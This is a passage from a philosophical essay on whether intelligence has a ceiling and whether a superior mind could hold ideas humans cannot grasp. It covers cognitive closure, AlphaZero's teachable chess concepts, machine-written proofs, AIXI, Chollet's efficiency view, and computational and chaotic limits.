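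One example is the task of recognizing strings in which a run of *a*'s is followed by exactly as many *b*'s. The simplest machine in the ranking, a finite automaton, has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. If it has ten states and reads eleven *a*'s one at a time, there are more counts than states, so at least two counts, perhaps three and eight, must leave it in the same state. From then on it handles both cases identically. If it correctly accepts three *a*'s followed by three *b*'s, it will also wrongly accept eight *a*'s followed by three *b*'s. A machine that can keep a pile of counters solves the problem by adding a counter for each *a* and removing one for each *b*. But the pile is empty by the time the *b*'s end, so this machine fails if an equal run of *c*'s has to follow.

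No amount of time would remove these limits. But the ranking ends with the Turing machine, and a person with enough paper can compute anything a Turing machine can. Yampolskiy replies that human computation is much more restricted in practice. So is machine computation, since a real computer has finite memory and is therefore, strictly speaking, a finite automaton with an enormous number of states. The ranking shows how much difference memory can make. It would show a difference in kind between people and machines only if somebody could build a machine more powerful than Turing's. Yampolskiy mentions theoretical models of such machines, but if Fox is right about physics, nobody can build one.

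Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it can never fully understand a mind with many more. This depends on whether "fully" means keeping track of every detail. A phone with 256 gigabytes of storage holds about two trillion bits, more than the lowest estimate of the brain's capacity that Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite. Engineers understand how phones work even though nobody could keep track of every bit.

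Yampolskiy sets a similarly high standard for explanations, asking that they be completely accurate as well as comprehensible. His example is a neural network that decides on mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that gives only the two most important facts omits ninety-eight others that might have changed the decision, while one that lists every weight is just a copy of the network. But this standard would rule out most human explanations too. Investigators explain plane crashes by identifying the failures that caused them, without mentioning every rivet. The example is more worrying if no short account could identify the facts that determined the decision, but then the obstacle is the length of the explanation, not a concept that people cannot form.

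He also predicts a barrier for concepts that would require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever tested that high. But IQ tests compare people with one another and don't measure how hard an idea can be. On the usual scale, a score of 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, and Earth has far too few people to calibrate it.

### Having a theory without grasping it

McGinn's opponents think he confuses two meanings of "understand". *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) distinguishes having a true theory from grasping it intuitively. People used to find it obvious that the sun goes round the earth, so they had an intuitive grasp of a false theory. Vlerick and Boudry argue that we could also have a true theory that never makes intuitive sense to us.

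Boudry and his co-authors give the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Hardly anyone can picture a tesseract, but its properties are easy to work out. A square that slides in a new direction traces out a cube, which has the square's four corners at the start and four more at the end. A cube that slides in a fourth direction has eight corners at the start and eight at the end, so a tesseract has sixteen. The starting and finishing cubes have twelve edges each, and each of the eight moving corners traces out another, for a total of thirty-two.

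Quantum mechanics, a more important example, describes a particle as being in two places at once. Nobody finds this intuitive, yet physicists use the theory to make extremely accurate predictions. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that McGinn's bafflement about consciousness is not evidence that the true theory is out of reach. They note that McGinn himself accepts that people have access to the strange theories of modern physics.

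This part of their reply succeeds, and it helps answer the question about a superior mind. If grasping an idea means picturing it effortlessly, another mind could almost certainly grasp ideas that we can't. A mind with four-dimensional imagination would find a tesseract as easy to picture as we find a cube. If grasping an idea means being able to state it, reason with it and test it, the examples don't support closure. But Deutsch needs a meaning between these two, because by "understand" he means knowing *why* something is so, and a physicist who can only calculate the right predictions may not know this. Vlerick and Boudry also concede that they have shown only that McGinn's argument fails to establish that the human mind is closed, not that it is open to everything.

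Boudry and his co-authors go further and argue that closure is unlikely once we look beyond the single, unaided brain. We can't see ultraviolet light or feel gravitational waves, but we have instruments that turn both into something we can perceive. Writing has extended our memory, and no climate scientist could model the atmosphere without mathematics and computers. People also think together. In their view, probably no single physicist understands everything that went into the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. These tools can be combined without any obvious end. Boudry and his co-authors therefore challenge anyone who believes in such mysteries to show, for each one, that *no possible* combination of tools would bring us closer to a solution.

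Nobody could meet that challenge, since it includes tools that nobody has invented. It is a fair reply to someone who claims that a particular problem is permanently insoluble, but the lack of an answer is not evidence that people can understand everything. If people do have a limit, Boudry and his co-authors expect progress to become gradually slower and more expensive rather than stop suddenly. That would be hard to tell apart from ordinary difficulty.

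As with Deutsch's replacement brain parts, the argument also needs a limit on what counts as a tool. If we credit people with whatever they and a superintelligent machine can work out together, the range claim becomes true by definition, even if no human can understand anything the machine says. A community that understands the Higgs boson contains physicists who understand each part and can explain it to the others, which is different from a community where one member understands everything and the rest trust what it tells them.

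### The eight modes

Bernard Jennings argues against quality superintelligence. He thinks the word "superintelligence" blurs the difference between better equipment and a better kind of mind. A machine with more speed and memory would be "super-equipped" in his terms, but its thinking would consist of the same operations as ours.

Jennings defines intelligence as the capacity to "resolve incoherence under constraint". Any mind has to cope with scarce resources, missing information and conflicting demands. He counts three types of constraint (resources, information and structure) and four ways to deal with them (reallocating, reinterpreting, restructuring and reorganising). Someone who misses the last train might spend the dinner money on a taxi, which reallocates a resource, or decide that arriving tomorrow is soon enough, which reinterprets the goal. From these types and responses Jennings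 derives eight "modes" of thinking, and he claims that there can't be a ninth. In his view, a mind that uses all eight as well as possible has reached the ceiling. More computing power would let it reach more results, but wouldn't give it a new kind of thought.

Three types of constraint and four responses make twelve combinations, so a proof would have to explain why four of them are excluded, leaving eight modes. It would also have to show that there is no fourth type of constraint and no fifth response. Jennings grants that his framework could be wrong, but he asks his opponents to say what a ninth mode would be like, and reports that he can't conceive of one. If human minds were closed to a ninth mode, no human could conceive of it, so both sides should expect him to fail.

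Even a complete list of modes would not establish Jennings's conclusion. Turing's clerk can run any program using only a few basic operations, so minds can share a short list of operations and still build very different things from them. A chimpanzee that leaves an empty fruit tree for a full one is reallocating its effort. If chimpanzees think in the same eight modes as we do, two minds can share all the modes without sharing all their ideas. If chimpanzees lack some of the modes or use them badly, we need a reason to believe that people use all eight as well as possible. Jennings's ceiling is the best possible use of the modes, which could be far above us.

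He also proposes a test. If a machine produces something it cannot explain to people, however much time and background they have, he thinks the output is something other than superior intelligence, perhaps noise. He says that a mathematician whose proof no colleague can follow has failed to communicate a proof, and that experts can explain anything to a motivated learner with enough time.

That last observation is about human experts and learners, who have the same kind of brain, so it isn't evidence about explanations between different kinds of brain. The test also assumes its conclusion. If "intelligent" partly means "explainable to people", then by definition nothing intelligent can be beyond human understanding. If monkeys were the judges, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers would count as noise. We can also often tell insight from noise without following the reasoning.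 If a machine claims that an enormous number is the product of two smaller ones, we can multiply them to check. If it designs a drug that cures people, it has discovered something, even if it can't explain the discovery to us.

### Too long to hold in mind

A person may fail to understand a machine's reasoning because it contains a concept that humans cannot form, or only because there is too much of it. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest. They showed that you can colour every whole number up to 7,824 red or blue without giving all three members of any triple the same colour, but that you cannot do this for the numbers up to 7,825. They proved the impossibility by using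 a supercomputer to check a vast number of cases, and the proof filled about 200 terabytes.

A person who read twenty-five characters a second and never slept would need about 250,000 years to read the proof. Each step is easy to check, and a good student could understand every concept in it. But nobody can take in the whole argument and see why it works.

Nobody knows whether the colouring fails at 7,825 for any reason beyond the cases themselves. If there is no such reason, a larger mind could remember more of the proof than we can but would understand no more of it. There may be a short reason that nobody has found, which we could follow if somebody told us. Or there might be a reason too long for a person to keep in mind and impossible to divide into chunks. A large enough mind could then see why the colouring fails, while people could only check that it does.

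In that last case, another mind would have an idea that no actual person will ever have. This would not be cognitive closure, nor would it refute the range claim, because a person with enough memory could have the idea too. McGinn's closure is more severe, since no amount of extra memory would help his creature arrive at the idea of atoms. Yampolskiy notes that some explanations may be too long to survey and others too complex to understand. In practice, these two obstacles can be hard to tell apart. He points out that any neural network could in principle be converted into a huge tree of "if" statements. People could read any line of the tree and still not understand the network.

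### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Machines that already outperform people at some task offer a way to test these ideas. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, examine the assumptions behind research into how neural networks reach their answers. They think this research can succeed only if they are right about the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their conjecture that people can understand the methods networks learn for handling new cases. The conjecture has some support, because a network has to pick up regularities in its data to handle new cases, and regularities allow a shorter description. But a short description may still be hard to understand. As they remark, compressing a computer file doesn't obviously make it easier to understand.

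Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested something similar with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. They wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and teach them to people. They represented each idea as a direction in the network's internal activity, and searched for directions that corresponded to a particular plan over several moves. They preferred directions with as few components as possible, so that each would capture only one idea.

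The researchers then discarded most of the candidate ideas, keeping only those that were new and teachable. To check that an idea was new, they compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on human games, and kept only directions that contained something found only in AlphaZero's. To check that it was teachable, they tested whether it helped another program that didn't yet have it. They turned the remaining ideas into chess puzzles and gave them to four of the world's leading grandmasters, including former world champions. The players tried some puzzles, studied the moves AlphaZero would have made, and then tried puzzles again. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its play than before.

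In one position most players would use a rook to capture on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back rank to regroup its pieces on the other side. This plan is easy to understand once someone has pointed it out. The new ideas often combined familiar principles in unusual ways, and Schut and colleagues conjecture that people miss them because of their assumptions about which principles matter in which positions. If so, the grandmasters could already express the ideas but were unlikely to think of them, much as Rule and Piantadosi suggest about relativity.

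Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge goes beyond ours but is "not beyond human grasp". The experiment supports this only for the ideas they taught. They had already removed ideas that another program had trouble learning, so the ones left were probably easier for people to learn too. Their method also could not find ideas that don't correspond to a single direction in the network. Four players is a very small sample, and since they are among the best in the world, the result doesn't show that ordinary players could learn the same things. Still, even the best players might have made nothing of ideas from a machine that had never seen a human game, and these players did learn from them.

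### Machine-written proofs in 2026

Mathematicians faced a much larger test on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, in the Free Press Journal, reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. Most results took about as much computing power as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

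Some readers could not follow the papers. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes how a senior colleague of its author found a solution to one of his favourite problems and tried to read it. He thought it so unintelligible that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". An editor who rejects a paper as unintelligible usually thinks that it is badly written, so his reaction does not necessarily mean that the model is the incomprehensible superior mind of McGinn's theory. According to the Free Press Journal, people edited the model's paper on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, to make it more readable, so at least in that case the difficulty was partly in the presentation.

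People or programs could follow some of the arguments well enough to find mistakes in them, including a sign error in a proof, a kind of mistake that human mathematicians also make. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of the sign error and revised fourteen others.

By then OpenAI had translated about 42 per cent of the main results into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof by applying rules by rote, like Turing's clerk. If a proof passes, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and mathematicians only have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. They can then know that a theorem is true while nobody can say why, which is close to the situation that Vlerick and Boudry describe. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s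 AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports the worry that the solutions may not be clear enough for others to understand the reasoning and build on it.

Independent confirmation was scarce in the days after the release. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the breakthroughs as confirmed by the group of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted. But according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the group said the collection included solutions to hundreds of open questions but did not endorse the findings. Engadget also quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the result. If people gave the model more help than OpenAI reports,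 the proofs are weaker evidence of what it can think of by itself.

A few days is too short a time to tell whether a proof is incomprehensible or just hard. When the mathematician Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, experts took about three years to work through it, and nobody concluded that he had a higher kind of mind. Evidence of closure would require a proof that Lean had confirmed but that the best mathematicians still could not understand after decades of study, even with the machine answering their questions. The proof would also have to be short enough to read, because otherwise its length alone might explain their failure.

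## Is there a highest possible intelligence?

It is hard to say what "infinite intelligence" would mean, though it may sound like the alternative to a ceiling. Numbers go on forever because we can always add one, but intelligence has no agreed unit to add. Some intellectual tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe, can also be done perfectly, which leaves nothing to improve. If "infinitely intelligent" means doing every task as well as possible, it describes a maximum, and "infinite" is the wrong word.

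The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that reason must be finite because every other physical dimension is. His examples are temperature, space, time and speed. Speed has a known maximum, but physicists do not know whether space is finite. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh makes the better argument that any thinking machine must obey the laws of physics, so it cannot, for example, send signals faster than light or know exactly when a radioactive atom will decay. A mind with access to a limited amount of matter and energy can also carry out only a limited number of steps of thought in a given time.

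A mind could be finite at every moment and still improve without end. Walsh replies that an AI might improve itself infinitely often and still gain little. If each improvement were half as large as the one before, the AI might never get beyond twice its original intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers that shrinking improvements can also add up without limit, as the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... does. He is right about the sum, but it grows so slowly that a process with no ceiling in theory could seem to have one in practice. The sum takes about 272 million terms to get past 20, which would be about 750,000 years if each term stood for a day's research.

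### The best possible agent

To show that intelligence has a maximum, we need a definition that lets us compare any two minds. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2007. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) explains that their measure gives every agent a score between zero and one.

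An environment here is anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a game of chess that pays a point for a win. The measure covers every environment that a computer program could generate. If *π* is the agent and *μ* an environment, the score is

Υ(*π*) = the sum, over all *μ*, of 2^(−K(*μ*)) × V(*π*, *μ*).

V(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale where the total never exceeds one. K(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Because the weights sum to at most one, the score can't exceed one either.

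AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had devised some years earlier, has the highest score. It starts with every program that might be generating its environment and gives more weight to the shorter ones. After each observation, it drops the programs that would have produced something else. It then works out the average reward the remaining programs would give for each possible next action, allowing for everything it might do afterwards, and takes the action with the highest average. AIXI is guaranteed the highest score because it maximises the same weighted average that the measure uses as a score.

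Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculations. Real machines can only approximate it. Even AIXI would not know everything, and it is the highest possible intelligence only in the sense that it makes the best use of limited information. If it had to choose between two identical doors, one of which led to a pit, it could only guess.

The measure is also partly arbitrary, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-bit command for chess, chess would have a weight of one half, and a program that could only play chess might outscore a person. There is a maximum score in any language, but how far we are from it depends on the language we choose.

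### How a small lead can matter

Even if intelligence has a maximum score, one agent can still have a large advantage over another. Hutter imagines a society of agents that are all close to AIXI, in which a tiny difference in score decides who survives or holds power. He compares this to a race won by a fraction of a second, but admits that the analogy is weak.

The arithmetic of the measure supports him more than the race does. If the shortest program for our world is 1,000 bits long, perfect performance in this world would add at most 2^(−1000) to an agent's score. Two agents that did equally well everywhere else would have scores that agreed to about 300 decimal places, even if one performed perfectly in our world and the other failed completely.

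More ordinary measures can be just as misleading when a task has many steps. If one mistake ruins the task, someone who gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will complete a hundred-step task about 13 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent accuracy the figure is 37 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is 90 per cent. An improvement of less than two percentage points per step therefore makes success almost seven times as likely.

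In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern uses chess ratings to estimate that the program Komodo in 2016 would have had an expected score of about 94 per cent in each game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If we treat this as its chance of winning a game, Komodo would win a five-game match 99.8 per cent of the time. Gwern also points out that animals get diminishing returns from extra neurons. A cat has about eleven times as many as a mouse but is not obviously eleven times as clever. People have about 113 times as many as a cat and may gain less from each one, yet they have transformed the planet.

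None of this shows how close people are to the maximum. Hutter wonders whether we might be near-optimal at achieving our goals. If so, machines with enormous computing power but no better channels to the outside world than ours would be more intelligent than us without being incomprehensible. His reason is that behaviour that seemed irrational often makes sense once we identify the right goal. This is weak evidence, since we can make almost any behaviour look rational by choosing a goal to fit it. Even a terrible chess player looks rational if we assume the goal is to lose. Hutter doubts that people are near the maximum but says he cannot rule it out.

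### Measures that go to infinity

The same progress can look finite on one scale and infinite on another. Hutter supposes that perfect chess scores 1 and that a program's score, *I*, rises steadily towards it. If we measure the program by 1/(1 − *I*) instead, the result is 10 when *I* is 0.9 and 1,000 when *I* is 0.999, and it goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible because nothing about the play itself becomes infinite.

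Engineers use a scale of this kind, called mean time between failures, to measure how long a system runs on average before it makes a mistake. A system that fails at one task in a hundred has a mean time between failures of a hundred tasks, and for a system that never fails the figure is infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses this example to show that a measure of capability could go to infinity without anything impossible happening. The system would have become 100 per cent reliable, possibly at easy tasks.

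Ord thinks the same caution applies to the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a system can complete at a given rate of success, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. Horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. But Ord argues that even an infinite horizon would mean only that the system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, which currently stop at about 16 hours. The system might still be bad at inventing things or learning as it goes. Another system might also do much harder work with less computing power.

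Chess ratings have no maximum. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 to odds of a hundred to one. Ord points out that chess programs' ratings have risen steadily while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, and that neither is clearly the right way to describe their progress. The rating formula would give a program that always beat an opponent an infinite lead over that opponent, but this lead would only measure its results at chess.

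### Six ceilings

Most people who study the subject expect an intelligence explosion to level off somewhere. Ord lists six places where it could happen:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even an optimal reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose a game with the odds stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.
- A given amount of matter and energy can support only so much intelligence. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
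- Each type of hardware has limits. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- Each type of algorithm has limits too. The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than the best program that could run on the same computer.
- Training data leave out a lot, especially what people know but never put into words.
- The AI that begins the process may have flaws that stop it before it reaches any of these limits.

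Only the limits of intelligence itself apply to every mind, whatever its resources. A shortage of matter and energy would constrain every mind in the solar system, but machines could overcome the other four limits by changing their hardware, algorithms or training. Ord complains that discussions of intelligence explosions sometimes assume that an explosion would end only at perfect rationality. If a lower limit ended it, the resulting machine could still be far more intelligent than humans, and it could also be worse than them at some skills.

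Only the ceiling on training data has an obvious connection to people. Language models learn largely from human writing, and Ord notes that much recent progress has come from practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. Where people have written little and no computer can check the answers, a system may stall, perhaps near the level of the people it learned from. That limit would apply to one way of training machines, not to machines in general. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess without any human games and became much better than the grandmasters.

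### Intelligence as a ratio

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) examines this definition in the form of a dialogue. Chollet thinks skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because engineers can train a system to almost any level of skill at a task with enough data, and that skill may be a poor guide to how the system would cope with something new. His measure accounts for the range of tasks the system can learn, how different they are from what it has seen, and how much knowledge and experience it needed. If two students start with the same knowledge and pass the same exam, the one who needed ten lessons has shown more intelligence than the one who needed a thousand.

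An efficiency has an upper limit. In a post that Noahpinion quotes, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He says that increasing it is less like making a tower taller than like making a ball rounder, because a nearly round ball can't get much rounder. A guessing game shows why such a bound exists. If somebody picks a whole number from 1 to 1,024, each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so no mind can be sure of finding the number in fewer than ten questions. A child who keeps halving the range is already at that limit. In most of science, however, nobody knows the minimum number of questions needed.

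Chollet's bound is closely related to AIXI. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, identifies the bound with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and favours shorter ones. AIXI learns by Solomonoff induction and also chooses actions.

In the same post, Chollet writes that individual smart people are not quite at the bound. He also expects machines to have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, although he thinks people can get most of this from external tools. So even on his view, the human level is not a maximum. A limit on the ratio also does not limit performance, because a learner no more efficient than a person could learn from a million times as much experience. Today's systems already do something like this. Patel estimates in *The sample efficiency black hole* that a person takes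 in about 200 million words or pieces of words by adulthood, whereas leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions.

Towell cites ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test how well a mind handles novelty, as evidence that people are highly efficient. Towell says that people score about 85 per cent and that AI systems do significantly worse. AI systems have since passed 85 per cent on the original version of the test, but this does not refute Chollet, because a score alone does not show how much training a system needed to reach it.

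Towell's own objection is that tools do not enlarge working memory. You can write 500 variables in a notebook, but you can still think about only seven or so at a time. He concludes that you could never see a pattern that involved all 500 and did not show up in any seven of them, which is too strong. For example, a lamp might light whenever an even number of 500 switches are on. Looking at only 499 of the switches doesn't help you predict the lamp, but you can predict it by going along the whole row and remembering only whether the number switched on so far is even or odd.

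*Discovering* the rule would be much harder, and Towell's better example of this is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem people had worked on for decades with the help of supercomputers. AlphaFold shows that a machine can find patterns that people had missed. It does not show that the machine uses data more efficiently than people do, because it learned from many thousands of known structures.

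### More than one scale

Kelly doubts that intelligence has a single scale that anyone could be at the top of. He says nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* similarly criticizes comparing successive AI models to a preschool child, a primary-school child and a clever teenager. We can extrapolate from that comparison only if growing up is movement along one dimension. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* adds that we can't tell from an excellent result on one type of task, such as an IQ test, how a system will do on others.

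These are good reasons to distrust any single number, but we can sometimes compare minds without one. If one mind can do everything another can, and do it better, it is more capable no matter how we weigh the abilities. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine relies on this kind of comparison, because the machine has to surpass people at *all* intellectual activities. But when each of two minds is better at something, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent. There might then be no single highest intelligence either, only many minds that could not improve at one thing without getting worse at another.

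Kelly asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" This is an odd question for him, because if "smarter than humans" means nothing, then "as smart as possible" means nothing either. He also says that calculators have passed us in arithmetic and search engines in memory, so if he means the maximum in each separate ability, people haven't reached it by his own account.

He also makes a stronger argument, based on the engineer's rule that a general-purpose device does each job worse than a device built only for that job. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel develops this idea in an essay for The Intrinsic Perspective. He describes an organism that tolerates heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents, is hardier than a tardigrade and hunts better than a pack of orcas. We can define such an organism, but it could not exist. Hoel thinks the same is true of superintelligence, based on a loose version of the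 "no free lunch" theorem.

The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including those with no pattern. On that average, every method does only as well as random guessing, so the theorem cannot show that people are near the top. Legg and Hutter's measure has a best agent because it gives more weight to problems with simple patterns. Hoel's looser principle, that getting better at one thing means getting worse at another, is plausible for minds that are already as good as their resources allow, but a reader commenting on his essay points out that we may be a long way from that point. People are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, despite any trade-offs. The reader adds that the speed of light limits every vehicle, but a vehicle can travel far below that limit and still be extremely fast by human standards.

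Hoel first published the essay in 2017. He has since acknowledged that single systems can do well at many tasks, and now expects to see general AI equal to people in his lifetime, but he still considers true superintelligence impossible.

### Problems that no program can solve

Computer science offers more exact limits. Walsh points out that more computing power cannot help with undecidable problems, for which no program gives the right answer in every case. The best-known is telling whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose somebody had written a tester that always got this right. We could then write a program that runs the tester on its own code, stops if the tester predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if the tester predicts that it will stop. The tester would be wrong either way, so no such tester can exist.

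Yampolskiy replies that a machine does not have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, and that there are many solvable problems at every level of difficulty. His reply could go further, because undecidability rules out only a single method that works for all cases. In 2024 an online collaboration finished determining which Turing machines with two symbols and five states eventually stop when started on a blank tape. Of those that stop, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. Nobody has done the same for six states. A better mind might manage that, and would then find seven states harder still. A superintelligence would face the same impossibility as people but could still settle far more cases.

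### Problems that take too long

Some problems can always be solved by a method that soon becomes too slow as the problem grows. Suppose you have 40 weights and want to know whether some of them add up to exactly one tonne. You can try every combination, but since each weight is either included or left out, there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a million combinations a second needs about 13 days. Each extra weight doubles the number of combinations, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more weights in the same time. Handling 60 weights in that time takes a computer a million times faster than the first.

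This is a serious problem for anyone who expects speed alone to produce unlimited ability. But a better method can help more than a faster machine. The original computer can divide the 40 weights into two groups of 20 and list every total that each group can make, which is about a million totals per group. It then sorts the second list and, for each total in the first, looks up whether the second contains the amount needed to reach a tonne. This takes a few seconds. The lists double in length only with every two extra weights, so a computer with enough memory can handle nearly twice as many weights as before, a gain of almost forty, compared with ten from the faster machine.

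Yampolskiy suggests, without giving an argument, that quantum computers or undiscovered kinds of computer would avoid these limits. For a search in which nothing guides the next guess, a quantum computer still needs roughly the square root of the usual number of tries. That is far fewer, but the number still doubles with every two weights added.

Some people have used this kind of arithmetic to argue that machines could not become much more intelligent by redesigning themselves. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The essay replies that the AI could produce an equally intelligent successor by copying itself. Each further gain might still take more effort,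 as Naam's model implies, but the point where the gains stop being worth the effort need not be anywhere near human intelligence.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Most famous results about intractable problems concern methods that must give a perfect answer even in the worst case. In practice, a good answer in ordinary cases is often enough. The travelling salesman problem is a standard example of intractability, yet according to Gwern's essay, researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible.

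The world tour counts against the idea that complexity makes machines useless, but it also counts against the idea that a superior mind would have much room to improve. A superintelligence could shorten that route by less than 0.05 per cent. Gwern points out that a shipping company with thin profit margins would be glad to save even one or two per cent, but this route doesn't have that much left to save.

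Walsh accepts that programs often solve intractable problems in practice, but says there are limits to how good their approximations can be. This is true for some problems, such as a puzzle with a long list of conditions that each require at least one of three options. Accepting or rejecting each option by coin toss satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. In the 1990s the computer scientist Johan Håstad showed that no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than seven eighths in every such puzzle, even when a perfect solution exists. His proof assumes, as most experts believe, that some answers are quick to check but not quick to find.

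But Håstad's result is also about the worst case. Programs that plan deliveries or airport traffic translate their problems into puzzles of much the same kind. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that one such program solved a puzzle with over a million variables and a hundred million conditions. Real problems usually have some structure that a program can exploit, and a better mind might recognise structure that we miss.

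Some problems are hard even in typical cases. In the LessWrong discussion *Complexity no bar to AI*, a commenter argues that complexity is a decent guide to difficulty, especially if we ask about average cases and approximate answers. Encryption depends on such problems. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but as far as anyone knows an ordinary computer cannot recover them from their product in a reasonable time. A superintelligence might be no better at this than we are, but it might not need to be. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency got round encryption by intercepting computers in the post, planting faults in software and stealing keys, and quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots could defeat humanity without solving intractable problems quickly, as long as they had better rules of thumb than the ones we inherited from evolution.

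The limits on intelligence lie above the human level even where they are harshest, as in the search for a combination of weights that totals a tonne. A person trying one combination a second nonstop would get through every combination of 20 weights in about 12 days. A machine trying a trillion a second could do the same for 60 weights in about the same time. Walsh, who expected in 2016 that machines would surpass people within 30 or 40 years, sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to its limits, and little reason to suppose that the limits must be far beyond it. Legg and Hutter's measure has a highest possible score, there is a limit to how efficiently anything can learn from a given body of data, and the matter within our reach could carry out only a search of limited size. But the reasoning behind these limits doesn't depend on the human brain, so we can't use it to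 work out how far above us they are.

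## What do randomness and chaos put beyond any mind?

Suppose that a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time and that no toss affects any other. If you know this, the best you can do is guess heads every time, which will be right about 70 per cent of the time. A superintelligence that knew only the results of past tosses would do no better on average.

No mind can exceed this limit, but some fall short of it. In experiments, people often guess heads on about 70 per cent of the tosses and tails on the rest, which makes them right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Minds can also differ in how many tosses they need to notice the bias and in how they then use it. If a casino offered even odds on this coin, a gambler who staked 40 per cent of her money on heads each time would typically double it about every eight tosses. One who staked everything on heads each time would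 predict the coin just as well, but would have a 97 per cent chance of going broke within ten tosses.

Nobody can avoid the other 30 per cent of errors, because they come from *irreducible uncertainty*, the uncertainty that remains even for the best possible predictor with the best obtainable data. The amount depends on what data we can obtain. If a camera measured how fast the coin was rising and spinning as it left your thumb, a fast computer might predict most tosses correctly. But as far as physicists know, no measurement would reveal when a radioactive atom will decay. Most everyday events are more like the coin toss. They look random because we haven't measured their causes precisely enough, so a mind that measured them more precisely could predict them better, though not much better in a chaotic system.

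### Twelve bounces

Jeffrey Heninger shows why in a calculation published by AI Impacts, which uses a simplified game of pinball. Three round discs stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is 5 cm. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no energy when it bounces, so it rolls at a constant speed. The aim is to keep the ball bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

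We never know exactly where the ball is, so imagine two parallel paths that it might be on, a tiny distance *d* apart. Because a disc is curved, the two paths strike it at slightly different angles. The angles differ by at least *d*/*R*, and the bounce doubles this difference, so the paths leave the disc in directions that differ by at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disc, the distance between the paths has grown to at least

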